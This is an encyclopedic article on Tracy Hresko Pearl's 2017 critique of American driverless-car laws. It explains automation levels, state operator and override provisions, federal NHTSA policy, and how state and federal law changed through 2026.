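# Tracy Hresko Pearl's "Fast &amp; Furious: The Misregulation of Driverless Cars" (2017)

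## American driverless-car law before the article, 2011 to 2016

*Fast & Furious: The Misregulation of Driverless Cars* (2017) is an article by Tracy Hresko Pearl, then a law professor at Texas Tech University, in the New York University Annual Survey of American Law. Pearl argued that American lawmakers, out of irrational fear and an unfounded faith in human drivers, had passed driverless-car laws that created new liability problems and did little for road safety. The article singled out two kinds of state law: operator provisions, which define who is legally the operator of a driverless car, and override provisions, under which a human is expected to be able to take back control.

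### The levels of automation

Cars called "driverless" vary widely in how much driving they leave to the person inside. SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, adopted that scale in 2016.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
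|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or only gives warnings | All the driving | An older car without cruise control |
| 1 | Helps with one part of the driving | Everything else | A car with basic cruise control |
| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watches the road at all times | A Tesla on Autopilot |
| 3 | Drives and watches the road in some conditions | Takes over when the system asks | A car that drives itself until it detects roadworks, then calls the driver back |
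| 4 | Does all the driving, within set places and conditions | Nothing, within those limits | A driverless taxi that keeps to one district of a city |
| 5 | Does all the driving, wherever a human could | Nothing | A car with no steering wheel or pedals that can go anywhere |

A person in a Level 2 car can take both hands off the wheel and both feet off the pedals but is still the driver, because the system may disengage without warning and detects too little of its surroundings to go unsupervised. Nobody needs to watch the road in a Level 5 car, or in a Level 4 car while it stays within its limits. A duty to watch the road therefore makes sense for semi-autonomous cars at Level 2 but is pointless for fully autonomous ones.

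At Level 3, the human may read or text while the car drives but must take over when prompted. Some companies doubted that this could work. *Hands on the Wheel* (Pearl 2018), a later article on semi-autonomous cars, reports that Ford did not think a quick handoff from car to driver was feasible, and that Google thought any human involvement would make its cars less safe.

During these years the public could buy nothing above Level 2, and few people had even that. Pearl puts the number of Level 2 cars in 2018 at between 90,000 and 200,000, out of more than 250 million U.S. vehicles. The first driverless-car statutes therefore covered cars that hardly anyone outside a company's test program had ridden in.

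### Who regulates what

American law regulates cars separately from their drivers. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which bind every manufacturer. The states license drivers, register vehicles, make and enforce traffic laws, and set the rules on insurance and crash liability. In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), NHTSA describes this division as clear and expects it to stay largely unchanged for automated cars.

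NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they are sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards before selling them. The agency tests a selection of vehicles from the fleet and can order a recall if it finds a breach of a standard or a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Its power over defects covers new technology that no standard mentions, but in practice it works after the fact. NHTSA spokesman Gordon Trowbridge told the *New York Times* in 2015 that a court would probably find the agency unable to stop the sale of a totally automated car until the car presented such a risk. In the account that Pearl quotes, proving the risk meant pointing to crashes or malfunctions that had already happened.

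The absence of a federal standard for automated driving also let states set requirements for the cars themselves as well as for the people in them. The 1966 Act preempts, or overrides, any state standard for a vehicle's performance that is not identical to the federal standard on the same point. The Supreme Court has held that a state law may also be preempted if it stands in the way of a federal safety standard. Both rules apply only where a federal standard exists.

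Federal and state law both assumed a human driver. In 1966 only a human could sense the road and decide how to respond, and the federal standards developed around vehicles with human drivers. NHTSA acknowledged this problem in 2016, when it raised the possibility of a new standard for cars with no steering wheel or brake pedal.

New York is the clearest example among the states. Section 1226 of its Vehicle and Traffic Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Control of steering mechanism*, requires drivers to keep at least one hand, or a prosthetic device, on the steering mechanism while the vehicle is moving. Senator Robach introduced two bills on the section in the State Senate, *An Act to repeal section 1226 of the vehicle and traffic law* (2015) and *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2016). The 2016 bill lists the section's last amendment as 1971. Neither bill changed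 the rule, and FindLaw's *Control of steering mechanism* gives the same wording as current in January 2026.

Pearl observes that such a rule would presumably make it illegal to ride in a Level 5 car that has no steering wheel. But the section applies only to a person who *operates* the car, and it leaves open whether someone who types in an address and then just rides is operating it.

Other states' codes were less restrictive. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had argued that automated cars were probably legal in most of the country because nothing forbade them. Under this argument, words like "driver" and "operator" could cover a person who sets the car in motion or sits ready to intervene. *The SDVs Are Coming!* (Peck, Fatehi and colleagues, 2015) adopts that reading for Minnesota, which had no driverless-car statute. If Smith was right, the new state laws mainly removed doubt about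 the cars' legality and attached conditions. California's legislature took a similar view in the preamble to its act, which describes existing law as neither permitting nor prohibiting the cars.

### The first state laws

Nevada passed the first driverless-car law in 2011, after what Gosselin (2015), in *Navigating the Policy Landscape to Bring Autonomous Vehicle Legislation to Your State*, describes as extensive lobbying by Google. Florida, California and the District of Columbia passed laws in 2012, and Michigan followed in December 2013. The five legislatures borrowed freely from one another. In Peck and colleagues' early 2015 comparison, however, the laws differed on the most basic question, whether an ordinary person could use such a car on a public road.

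Nevada allowed driverless cars under regulations that its statute required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write. The regulations took effect in March 2012. Either the manufacturer or a licensed certification facility had to certify the car. The car needed a visible sign that it was driving itself, an alert for system failures, and a recorder that kept at least thirty seconds of sensor data from before a collision. Its user needed a special endorsement on a driver's license. Companies that wanted to test cars had to show insurance or post a bond of $5 million. The regulations had first required $1 million. According to testimony in the state senate, the increase was meant to keep out laypeople and "knowledgeable hobbyists".

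Florida adopted Nevada's definitions and most of its equipment rules but dropped the endorsement, so anyone with a valid driver's license could use an autonomous car. It was stricter about testing, requiring a human to actively monitor the car and be able to intervene. A Florida company's engineers therefore worked under a tighter rule than its eventual customers would. This is defensible if a car on sale can be assumed to have passed its tests, but that assumption depended on the manufacturer, because no Florida agency had written any regulations by early 2015 and NHTSA approved nothing in advance.

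The District of Columbia allowed public use of driverless cars if someone sat in the driver's seat, ready to take control. It also allowed only recent models of ordinary cars to be converted into self-driving ones. In 2014 its motor vehicle department proposed adding a license endorsement, a training certificate and special license plates.

California passed the most elaborate law but was the slowest to move on public use. Its 2012 statute left the details to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, whose September 2014 regulations covered testing. Manufacturers first had to prove the technology under controlled conditions that simulated real roads. Test drivers had to sit where they could take control immediately. They also needed three years with a license, a fairly clean driving record, a behind-the-wheel training course, and no conviction for driving under the influence. Rules for selling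 the cars to the public were still in draft at the end of 2016.

Michigan's 2013 law allowed only manufacturers of automated technology, not the public, to operate driverless cars. Manufacturers could operate them only for testing, with a licensed employee or contractor inside to monitor the car and step in if necessary.

These rules varied widely from state to state. A Floridian with an ordinary license could in principle use a car that a Nevadan needed an endorsement for and that nobody in Michigan could use outside a test program. Think tanks including the RAND Corporation were already warning that inconsistent state rules could hold back the technology. The number of states considering legislation was growing. Gosselin counted sixteen with bills under consideration in mid-2015 and eighteen that had rejected such bills, or let them lapse, in the previous session. Tennessee passed a law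 that stopped its cities from banning cars merely because they were automated. Arizona acted by executive order rather than legislation. In August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey told state agencies to support testing on public roads, according to *Legal Landscape*, a survey from the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP). Some other states only commissioned studies, according to a Nevada Legislature research brief.

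The definitions in these statutes bear on Pearl's charge that state law ignored the difference between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous cars. Nevada defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". It expressly excluded adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and similar aids, unless in combination they let the car drive without that control or monitoring. Florida used the same definition, and Michigan had a similar exclusion. On the most natural reading, these laws do not cover a Level 2 car, which a person must monitor at all times. NHTSA read them similarly in 2013, as aimed at cars that drive themselves. Nevada, Florida and Michigan also exempted the user of a self-driving car from their bans on using a phone at the wheel, which suggests that the legislatures expected the car to monitor the road. But the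 definitions did not separate cars that may need a driver to take over from cars that never will.

### Federal guidance in 2013 and 2016

NHTSA first responded to the state laws by asking for caution. Its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, of May 2013, used its own five-level scale, from 0 to 4. The top level, a car that drives a whole trip without needing a human ready to take over, corresponds roughly to SAE's Levels 4 and 5 together. The agency knew of no such car. It thought detailed federal or state regulation of the technology was premature, and it worried that early rules could delay safer cars.

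It advised states to allow self-driving cars on public roads only for testing. It said a properly licensed driver should sit in the driver's seat, ready to take control, and be able to do so at once by pressing a button or using the brake, accelerator or steering wheel. It also recommended that companies report crashes, near crashes and times when the car prompted its driver to take over. If a state insisted on letting the public use the cars, it should at least require a licensed driver in the seat, available at all times. The District of Columbia already required someone in the seat, but Nevada and Florida did not.

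NHTSA based its advice about retaking control on the state of the technology. During testing, someone who knows the system has to take over when it fails. That is a good reason to put a trained employee behind the wheel of a prototype, but a much weaker reason to keep a passenger on alert in a finished Level 4 car. The agency called the guidance provisional and promised to reconsider it as the technology matured.

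In early 2016, NHTSA (2016) updated its statement, promised a model policy for the states within six months, and conceded that its existing powers were probably insufficient. The Obama administration proposed to spend $3.9 billion over ten years on driverless cars and the infrastructure for them. In September, NHTSA published the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, a document of more than a hundred pages. The agency issued it as guidance rather than binding rules because guidance was quicker.

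The policy asked manufacturers to send NHTSA letters explaining how they had addressed matters such as cybersecurity, privacy, crashworthiness and data recording. Miller, Beales and Pérez (2016) note in *NHTSA's Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, a comment submitted to the agency, that NHTSA wanted these letters at least four months before a company tested new automated features on public roads. The agency said it might later make the letters compulsory. Approval before sale was only one of the new powers it was considering.

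The policy mainly addressed what NHTSA called highly automated vehicles, those at Level 3 and above, in which the system monitors the road. Pearl later complained that it did "virtually nothing" to make Level 2 cars safe. That is a little harsh, because NHTSA applied most of its general guidance to Level 2 as well and asked for the same letter. It also urged manufacturers to plan for drivers who trust the system too much, for example by monitoring the driver and bringing the car to a safe state if attention lapses. But manufacturers could ignore all of this guidance, and Level 2 cars were the automated cars people were buying.

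The policy offered states a model under which the federal government would regulate the performance of automated vehicles and states would continue to handle licensing, traffic law, insurance and liability. A company that wanted to test would apply to a lead agency in each state, name its trained and licensed test drivers, and show that it could pay at least $5 million in damages. Once cars were on sale, those up to Level 3 would still need a licensed driver. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car would need a license, at least within the conditions the car was built for, which was very different from the 2013 advice. The model also suggested that states might treat the automated system itself as the "driver" under traffic law from Level 3 upward, unlike the operator provisions then in force.

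NHTSA wanted state laws to be consistent enough to avoid a patchwork, but not necessarily identical, and it said that states should not turn its guidance for manufacturers into legal requirements. In a November 2016 comment that Pearl quotes, Tesla argued that states could reasonably read the policy as encouragement to legislate, and that by drafting a model framework NHTSA "invites the very patchwork regulation that it seeks to avoid". Google asked the agency to delete language that states might take as an invitation to legislate.

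Both companies stood to gain from a single national rulebook, and the patchwork of state laws was older than the policy. Still, California had already given them an example of a state proposing to make the voluntary federal guidance mandatory. After the policy appeared, California's Department of Motor Vehicles published revised draft regulations that would require manufacturers to have a permit to test cars and, later, to put them into public use. To get one, a manufacturer would have to certify that it had followed NHTSA's guidance and submit a copy of its letter to the agency.

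## What the article argued and recommended in 2017

In *Fast & Furious*, Pearl (2017) noted an apparent consensus that traffic law, written for human drivers, had to change, but she objected to what legislatures had done about it. She wrote that they felt some urgency to amend the old laws or "at least pass some semblance of a framework" for driverless cars. In her view, the resulting laws ignored the difference between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous cars, put unwarranted liability on humans, held back the technology, and might reward people for intervening when the car would have driven more safely alone. She thought both operator provisions and override provisions had these faults. The wording of the provisions varied more than those two labels suggest, so how far she was right depends on the provision.

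### The wording of the provisions

Section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes, *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), makes a person the operator of a self-driving car when that person "causes the vehicle's autonomous technology to engage", whether or not the person is in the car. The rule applies only "for purposes of this chapter", the state's traffic code, and does not apply where "the context otherwise requires".

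Nevada reached the same result by regulation. Smith (2012), in *Backseat Driving*, quotes a late draft under which the person who causes the car to engage is its operator, and the state treats the operator as the driver when enforcing its traffic laws. An earlier draft would instead have given the technology itself a driver's rights and duties where a car needed no driver. Smith asked what "causes" a car to engage, whether a company could be the person who does so, and whether a motor vehicle department may declare someone the driver of a car that by statute drives itself. The final regulations, as Peck and colleagues summarize them, kept the human operator.

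Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who engaged the technology. Pearl later described the operator in these laws as the person who turns on the car's engine, which is slightly imprecise. In Florida, someone who starts the engine and then drives by hand is an ordinary driver, and the provision matters only once the automated driving system is engaged.

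In 2018 Pearl counted four states and the District of Columbia with override provisions, which would require drivers to retake control in some circumstances, but her note cites only California, Florida, Nevada and the District. The fourth state is probably Michigan, whose testing law required someone in the car who could take over. Her Nevada citation is also wrong. She cites the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Adoption of regulations to authorize operation; requirements* (2013), which only requires the motor vehicle department to write regulations. Nevada's override rule is in the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Testing autonomous vehicle* (2015), and applies only to test cars.

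The table below sets out what each law required. It also draws on the District of Columbia Code, *Autonomous vehicles permitted* (2017), the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Vehicle to meet federal standards and regulations for registration* (2013), and the University of Washington Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic's *Autonomous Vehicle Law Report and Recommendations to the ULC* (2014). Law students and faculty wrote the clinic's report for the Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts model state laws.

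| Jurisdiction | Test cars | Cars in public use |
|---|---|---|
| California | A driver in the seat who can take control immediately | The maker certifies that the operator can take control in several ways, including by brake, accelerator or steering wheel |
| Florida | Until 2016, a person in the car who monitors it and can intervene | A means of disengaging the system within the operator's easy reach, and an alert if it fails |
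| Nevada | A person seated, monitoring, and able to take manual control after a failure or in another emergency | A means of disengaging the system, and an alert to take manual control if it fails |
| Michigan | A person in the car who monitors it and can intervene | Not allowed |
| District of Columbia | Same rule as for public use | A manual override, and a driver in the control seat "prepared to take control of the autonomous vehicle at any moment" |

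Of these laws, only the District's requires the user of a finished car to sit ready to take over. The others mostly require the manufacturer to make taking over possible. An alert to take manual control implies that the operator should respond, and Pearl may have had that in mind. But outside the District, these provisions give an ordinary passenger no reason to second-guess a car that appears to be working.

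### The charges

The charge that the laws treated all levels alike is partly right. As the previous section explained, Nevada, Florida and Michigan wrote definitions that exclude Level 2 cars. So did California and the District, the latter in the District of Columbia Code, *Definitions* (2017). But the laws do treat Levels 3, 4 and 5 alike. Requiring a driver in the control seat is a sensible precaution at Level 3 but serves no purpose in a Level 4 car operating within its limits, and the District's rule makes a Level 5 car without a steering wheel illegal.

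Pearl called the state laws both overbroad and unduly narrow. A law can be both if it requires a standby driver in cars that never need one but leaves out Level 2 cars, whose drivers do have to pay attention. The University of Washington clinic had noticed this omission in 2014. It proposed to count a car as autonomous if it could drive without active human control or monitoring "for any duration of time", so that a manufacturer could not escape regulation by pointing out that its car needed monitoring most of the time. The clinic thought that such partial systems might be riskier than the more advanced ones.

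The criticism about liability applies mainly to operator provisions, which give a driver's legal duties to someone who may have only chosen a destination. Nevada's position was especially awkward because its statute required the state's license endorsement to recognize that a person "is not required to actively drive an autonomous vehicle".

Pearl's third charge is that people held responsible for whatever a driverless car does have a reason to grab the wheel whenever it does something alarming, even if the car is right. Reason's *Will Politicians Block Our Driverless Future?* describes a test ride on which US Senator Nelson took the wheel and touched the brake as the car approached a concrete wall. He was then told that the car would have made the turn, but said he was still glad he had grabbed the wheel. The story shows how strong the instinct to intervene is, but also that people do so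 without any legal incentive.

The University of Washington clinic worried about the opposite incentive. If the manufacturer pays for crashes in autonomous mode, a driver who sees one coming may choose not to intervene, because taking over might shift the blame to the driver. The clinic therefore wanted drivers to have a duty to intervene whenever safety or the efficient use of the road required it. Which danger is greater depends on how often a human would handle the situation better than the car, and so on the level of automation. The clinic's worry seems more serious for a Level 3 car that has just signaled the driver to take over, while Pearl's seems more serious for a Level 4 car that works as designed.

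Pearl's last criticism was that the laws chill development. She was firmer about this in 2017 than a year later, when she wrote only that they "could" do so. Development might slow because buyers do not want to answer for a computer's mistakes, or because companies cannot build a single model for all states. Peck and colleagues expected Nevada's operator rule to encourage development instead. They thought the rule potentially settled several questions of liability and, by allowing the operator to be somewhere else, encouraged companies to develop cars with nobody inside.

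Pearl objected to the patchwork of state laws mainly because of the problems it posed for manufacturers. A company has to program a self-driving car to obey traffic law, so it needs to know the law before it sells the car. Pearl reported the industry's doubts about building cars that would comply in all fifty states. Google and General Motors, among others, had asked Congress to put the federal government in charge. This argument is stronger against override provisions than against operator provisions, because a company cannot add a steering wheel when a car crosses into the District, but it can sell the same car in two states that send the traffic ticket to different people.

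### A red light and a cyclist

Suppose a woman with a Florida driver's license sits alone in the back seat of a Level 4 car, types in an address and presses start. The car runs a red light and hits a cyclist.

She gets the ticket because she caused the technology to engage, and Florida's operator provision applies to the traffic code. Her lawyer could cite the words "unless the context otherwise requires" and argue that a rule about red lights presupposes someone who is watching for them. That argument would probably fail, since the provision seems designed to name a responsible person in this situation. Nevada would also treat her as the driver. So would California, because nobody is in the driver's seat. Even if she had stayed at home and sent the car out empty, she would still be the operator under Florida law.

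In a state with no such law, the answer would be uncertain. Smith thought it might stay uncertain until a police officer stopped an automated car and issued a ticket, the recipient challenged it, and a court with statewide authority ruled.

The cyclist's lawsuit is a separate matter, and Pearl needs more support for her inference that treating the passenger as the "operator" leads to unwarranted liability. To win damages for negligence, the cyclist must show that the passenger failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The operator provision does not establish that she was careless. She had no controls within reach and no reason to distrust the car. Florida exempts users of self-driving cars from its texting ban, so it would be odd to call her negligent for looking at her phone. The case would be different if she had ignored a warning light or sent the car out in weather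 it was not built for. The University of Washington clinic similarly recommended that people be liable for negligently engaging or disengaging the technology.

The inference does have some basis, because courts in many states treat a breach of a traffic statute as negligence in itself, or at least as evidence of negligence, unless the defendant has a good excuse. If the law deems the passenger to have run the light, the cyclist's lawyer can rely on that breach, and the passenger then has to explain it. She would have to hire a lawyer to argue that she could not have prevented it, though a judge might well accept that argument.

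The cyclist can also sue the manufacturer. Operator provisions do not shield the company, and the clinic thought existing product liability law could handle a claim over the design, the manufacture of this particular car, or a failure to warn. Under the Florida Statutes, *Exemption from liability for manufacturer when third party converts vehicle* (2016), the original maker of an ordinary car is exempt only from liability for defects that someone else introduced by converting it into a self-driving one. That would not help a company that had built the self-driving car itself. But proving a software defect is expensive, so a cyclist with a modest injury may find it easier to pursue the passenger and her insurer, which is perhaps the best argument for Pearl's charge.

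An override duty would expose the passenger to more risk than the operator label does. In the District she would have had to sit in the control seat, prepared to take over at any moment. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 44 feet a second. A person who trusts the car to brake will notice late that it hasn't, and then has to find the pedal. If she was asleep, the cyclist could argue that she broke a rule meant to prevent this kind of crash. If she was alert but reacted too slowly, she could answer that the rule required her only to be prepared. The District's text does not specify when a driver must take control.

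### The case for the lawmakers

Legislators had better reasons for these laws than the fear and misplaced faith in human drivers that Pearl attributed to them. One reason is that traffic law has to be enforced against someone. Smith gives the example of California's reckless driving statute, which punishes a "person who drives" with disregard for safety and may not apply to anyone if no person is driving. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, later warned of a "potentially dangerous loophole" in the laws of states that stopped treating the human as the driver without licensing whoever controlled the system instead. The gap is real, although trial lawyers have an interest in keeping defendants available. An operator provision easily fills it with a person whom the police can identify and who, in Nevada, had to show proof of insurance.

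The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic gave legislators another reason to include override provisions. The treaty, which the United States ratified in 1950, requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Smith pointed out that an opponent might use it to challenge a state law that allowed automated driving. He later concluded, according to Peck and colleagues, that a car could satisfy the treaty if a human occupant could intervene. On that reading, override provisions could help protect a state law from such a challenge. Peck and colleagues thought the treaty mattered less than Smith did, partly because the federal government had accepted state regulation of the cars and foreign governments were also pursuing the technology.

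The technology was also unproven. The University of Washington clinic listed tasks that a fully autonomous car would have to manage, such as reading temporary road signs, yielding to ambulances and following a police officer's hand signals. It concluded in 2014 that such cars were at least a decade away. Until then, it thought people should stay awake, upright and facing the road, though they need not actively monitor it. A legislature that expected mostly Level 3 cars for ten years could reasonably write its law for Level 3. The weakness of this defense is that the District put no time limit on its rule, whereas the clinic's proposal would have lapsed once regulators allowed it.

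Finally, a patchwork lets states learn from each other. Other states could in principle compare Nevada, which had a license endorsement, with Florida, which had none. States could also correct their own rules. In 2016 Florida stopped requiring a human operator in the car, as long as the operator could be alerted to a failure and stop the car remotely, according to a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, *Florida Law Creates Opportunity for AVs in the Sunshine State*. In practice, so few people used the cars that comparing states taught little, but for the same reason a bad rule did little harm before a legislature could repeal it.

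### Lighter rules, stronger protection, or better-fitted ones

Other critics of the law wanted quite different remedies. Thierer and Hagemann (2015), writing in the Wake Forest Journal of Law & Policy, wanted regulators to hold back. They feared that policy based on hypothetical worst cases would keep the best cases from happening, and they trusted courts to adapt tort law to injuries the cars caused. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog thought a fully autonomous transportation system was decades away at best and wanted firmer rules in the meantime. It also expected corporate responsibility, liability and insurance to matter far more as the cars spread. In a 2016 comment that Pearl quotes, it complained that federal policy stressed driver training but set no mandatory standards for it, even though some consumers had been led to believe that their Level 2 cars could do more than they could.

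Both sides therefore relied on lawsuits. Thierer and Hagemann thought liability after a crash made much advance regulation unnecessary, while Consumer Watchdog saw liability as a protection that the new technology must not erode. An operator provision is a problem for both views if it leads injured people to sue a passenger instead of the company that designed the car.

Pearl shared Thierer and Hagemann's suspicion of laws made out of fear but did not conclude that there should be less law. She argued that operator and override provisions "should be revised significantly or struck down". In their place, she wanted laws and regulations tailored to particular levels of automation and informed by the growing research that she read as suggesting fully autonomous cars were far safer than human drivers.

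Repeal is simpler, since a court can strike down a provision only on legal grounds. One possible ground, based on Smith's question about Nevada, is that a department may have exceeded its powers if it declared a human to be the driver of a car that the legislature had defined as driving itself. That argument would not work against Florida or California, where the legislature wrote the operator provision.

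In the red-light case, a rule tailored to levels would assign responsibility differently depending on the car. At Level 2, the person behind the wheel would be the driver and would get the ticket. At Level 3, responsibility would depend on whether the car had signaled for help early enough for the person to respond. At Level 4, the passenger would not be liable while the car was operating within its limits, so the state would need to hold someone else responsible. A Florida Senate bill, *SB 1066* (2017), proposed making the autonomous technology the operator under traffic law, much as Nevada's abandoned draft had done. Because software cannot pay a fine, such a rule works only if it also names a company or an owner to pay it.

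Pearl's recommendation to remove the standby driver depends more on the safety research than the recommendation not to ticket passengers. Removing the driver is safe only if the car can do without one, but ticketing a passenger who had no way to stop the car is hard to justify even if the car drives no better than an average person.

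## How state and federal law changed after 2017

Within about two years of Pearl's article, Texas and Florida had both passed laws that do not treat a driverless car's passenger as its operator. Michigan had already done so in December 2016, and Nevada's regulators had drafted a similar rule and dropped it by 2012, so the idea did not start with Pearl. Georgia, however, adopted nearly the same rule in 2017 that she had criticized.

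| State | Year of the rule | Who answers under traffic law while the system drives |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 2016 | The automated driving system, if it can work without a human operator |
| Texas | 2017 | The owner of the automated driving system |
| Georgia | 2017 | Anyone who "causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move or travel" with the system engaged |
| Florida | 2019 | The automated driving system |
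| California | 2012, with an addition in 2026 | The person in the driver's seat or, if it is empty, the person who engaged the system; police can now also send a notice to the manufacturer |

The Texas act makes the system's owner the operator only for judging compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws. That limit partly addresses Pearl's worry about liability, because being the operator under traffic law is little evidence of carelessness. Florida kept the opening of its old provision, including the words "unless the context otherwise requires", but made the operator the system itself instead of the person who engages it. Michigan also addressed traffic rules that assume a human driver, by providing that the system is "deemed to satisfy electronically all physical acts" the law requires of a driver.

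Some states also relaxed their override provisions over the same period. Texas and Florida no longer require a licensed human to operate a car that is driving itself. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had required a test driver in the seat, began offering permits in April 2018 for testing with nobody inside and for public use of driverless cars.

### The red light again

In the earlier example, a woman is in the back seat of her Level 4 car in Florida when it runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Before the 2019 change, she would have received the ticket. Now the software is the operator and she has broken no traffic rule, so the cyclist's lawyer can no longer cite her violation as evidence of negligence. But the officer has nobody obvious to ticket, because the provision does not name a company to pay the fine. A prosecutor might cite the phrase "unless the context otherwise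 requires", which the woman's lawyer would have used under the old law, to argue that a fine requires someone who can pay it. A court that agreed would still have to choose among the car's manufacturer, the software's developer and the car's owner.

In Texas, the ticket goes to the owner of the automated driving system. If she had hailed a robotaxi, that would be the company. If she had bought the car, the answer would depend on what she bought. A company that licenses its software to buyers could remain the system's owner, but a court might read the statute to mean the owner of the car in which it is installed. She would then be the operator again, this time because she bought the car. *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the Southern California Law Review, points out that Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, deploys its cars only in fleets, so the question has had little practical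 importance so far.

Since July 2026, a 2024 California act has instead let police officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The notice carries no fine of its own, but the company has to pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend the company's permit and take its whole fleet off the road. For one red light, a notice is a milder sanction than a ticket, but it could be much more serious for a company that collects dozens.

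Texas has since moved a little toward California's model. Under a law passed in 2025, companies need the state's authorization to run driverless vehicles commercially (ABC13 Houston, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Arizona instead applies its existing ride-hailing rules to robotaxis (*Regulating Robotaxis*).

### Forty thousand laws

Operator provisions are a small part of the law that assumes a human driver. Hubbard and Starger (2025) report in *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles* that more than 40,000 state laws are unclear or ineffective when applied to automated vehicles. They call their study the first comprehensive empirical one on the subject, and conclude that updating the legal definitions of "driver" and "operator" would fix more than 80 percent of these laws.

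That leaves as many as 8,000 laws that need separate decisions. A rule that drivers must turn on their headlights at dusk still works once the law defines the driver as a computer. But if a rule requires drivers to help the injured after a crash, somebody has to decide whether the company must send a person, call an ambulance, or do nothing. New York's requirement to keep a hand on the steering mechanism would also remain in force under a new definition, unless the legislature added something like Michigan's clause on physical acts. The total counts all laws equally, though, so an obscure rule about hand signals has the same weight as one that determines who pays for a broken leg.

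If one pair of definitions accounts for four-fifths of the problems, the study supports one of Pearl's central points, that the definition of the operator is more than a technicality. Like Pearl, Hubbard and Starger dislike the patchwork of laws, which they call incoherent.

Pearl criticized state legislatures for rushing to pass laws, whereas Hubbard and Starger found that most states had done nothing of their own to prepare for driverless cars and that a minority had enacted inconsistent reforms. The two criticisms are compatible, since Pearl wrote about the few states that acted early and Hubbard and Starger looked at all of them. But they suggest different remedies. Striking down a bad operator provision, as Pearl proposed, returns a state to the older law that Hubbard and Starger consider unfit for driverless cars. A new definition of "operator" helps only if it makes the right party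 responsible. Georgia, for example, updated its definition but assigned responsibility to the passenger.

Some states have moved slowly. Nevada passed the first driverless-car law in 2011. As of October 2026, Illinois lawmakers might return to a bill on testing self-driving vehicles and studying their place in public transit, according to Malevska (2026) in *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated*.

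Hubbard and Starger want the federal government to work out best practices with the states and pay states to adopt them, as it did for commercial driver's licenses. States would still write their own laws. Congress has mostly considered a less flexible approach.

### Federal law from guidance to rules

In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. It would also have let NHTSA exempt up to 100,000 of these vehicles a year per manufacturer from the federal safety standards, up from 2,500. A similar Senate bill, the AV START Act, cleared committee that October but never reached a floor vote, after several Democratic senators objected that it did too little for safety. Both bills expired at the end of 2018.

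NHTSA then acted under its existing powers. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. Pearl had accused the agency of doing almost nothing about Level 2 cars. The order did not by itself make those cars safer, but it gave the agency a regular supply of crash reports and, unlike the 2016 guidance, was compulsory. In 2022 NHTSA also adapted its occupant protection rules to vehicles without manual controls.

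The second Trump administration has gone further in removing requirements written for human drivers. In August 2025 NHTSA granted Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, an exemption to demonstrate vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals on public roads. That exemption applied only to Zoox, but in June 2026 the agency proposed a general rule that would drop the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

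Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in an interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a car no human will ever drive would still have to meet the same performance requirements, but could do so without a pedal. The change would help Tesla, which plans to sell or run its Cybercab robotaxi without traditional controls. Such cars may also be allowed to omit mirrors. Steering wheels are a smaller obstacle because the federal standards do not require them and refer to them only indirectly.

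The agency also plans to add requirements. Before President Trump's term ends, it wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. In a national strategy dated September 3, 2026, and announced in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the U.S. Department of Transportation promises the first federal safety standards for how competently these vehicles drive.

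NHTSA seems unlikely to meet that deadline. *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that the agency finds it easier to investigate and recall vehicles than to write rules, and NHTSA itself has said that rulemaking generally takes longer than any of its other tools. But if NHTSA does issue the standards, the 1966 Act would preempt differing state performance standards for automated driving, which would shift power from the states to the federal government without a new statute.

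### The bills in Congress

The main bill on passenger cars is a new SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted against the draft, but still expected a bipartisan law eventually.

*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) centers on the "safety case", a document in which a manufacturer sets out claims, arguments and evidence that its automated driving system is safe enough. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and how the system detects cyclists, school buses and emergency vehicles. The manufacturer would need a safety case before selling a car but would give it to NHTSA only on request.

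Once a company had developed a safety case, no state could prohibit the company "in whole or in part" from selling the vehicle or putting it into interstate commerce. States also could not demand their own crash reports from manufacturers, who would report to a national database instead. But states would keep their traffic, registration and insurance rules, and any authority over a vehicle's operation that is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the system. Injured people could still sue at common law.

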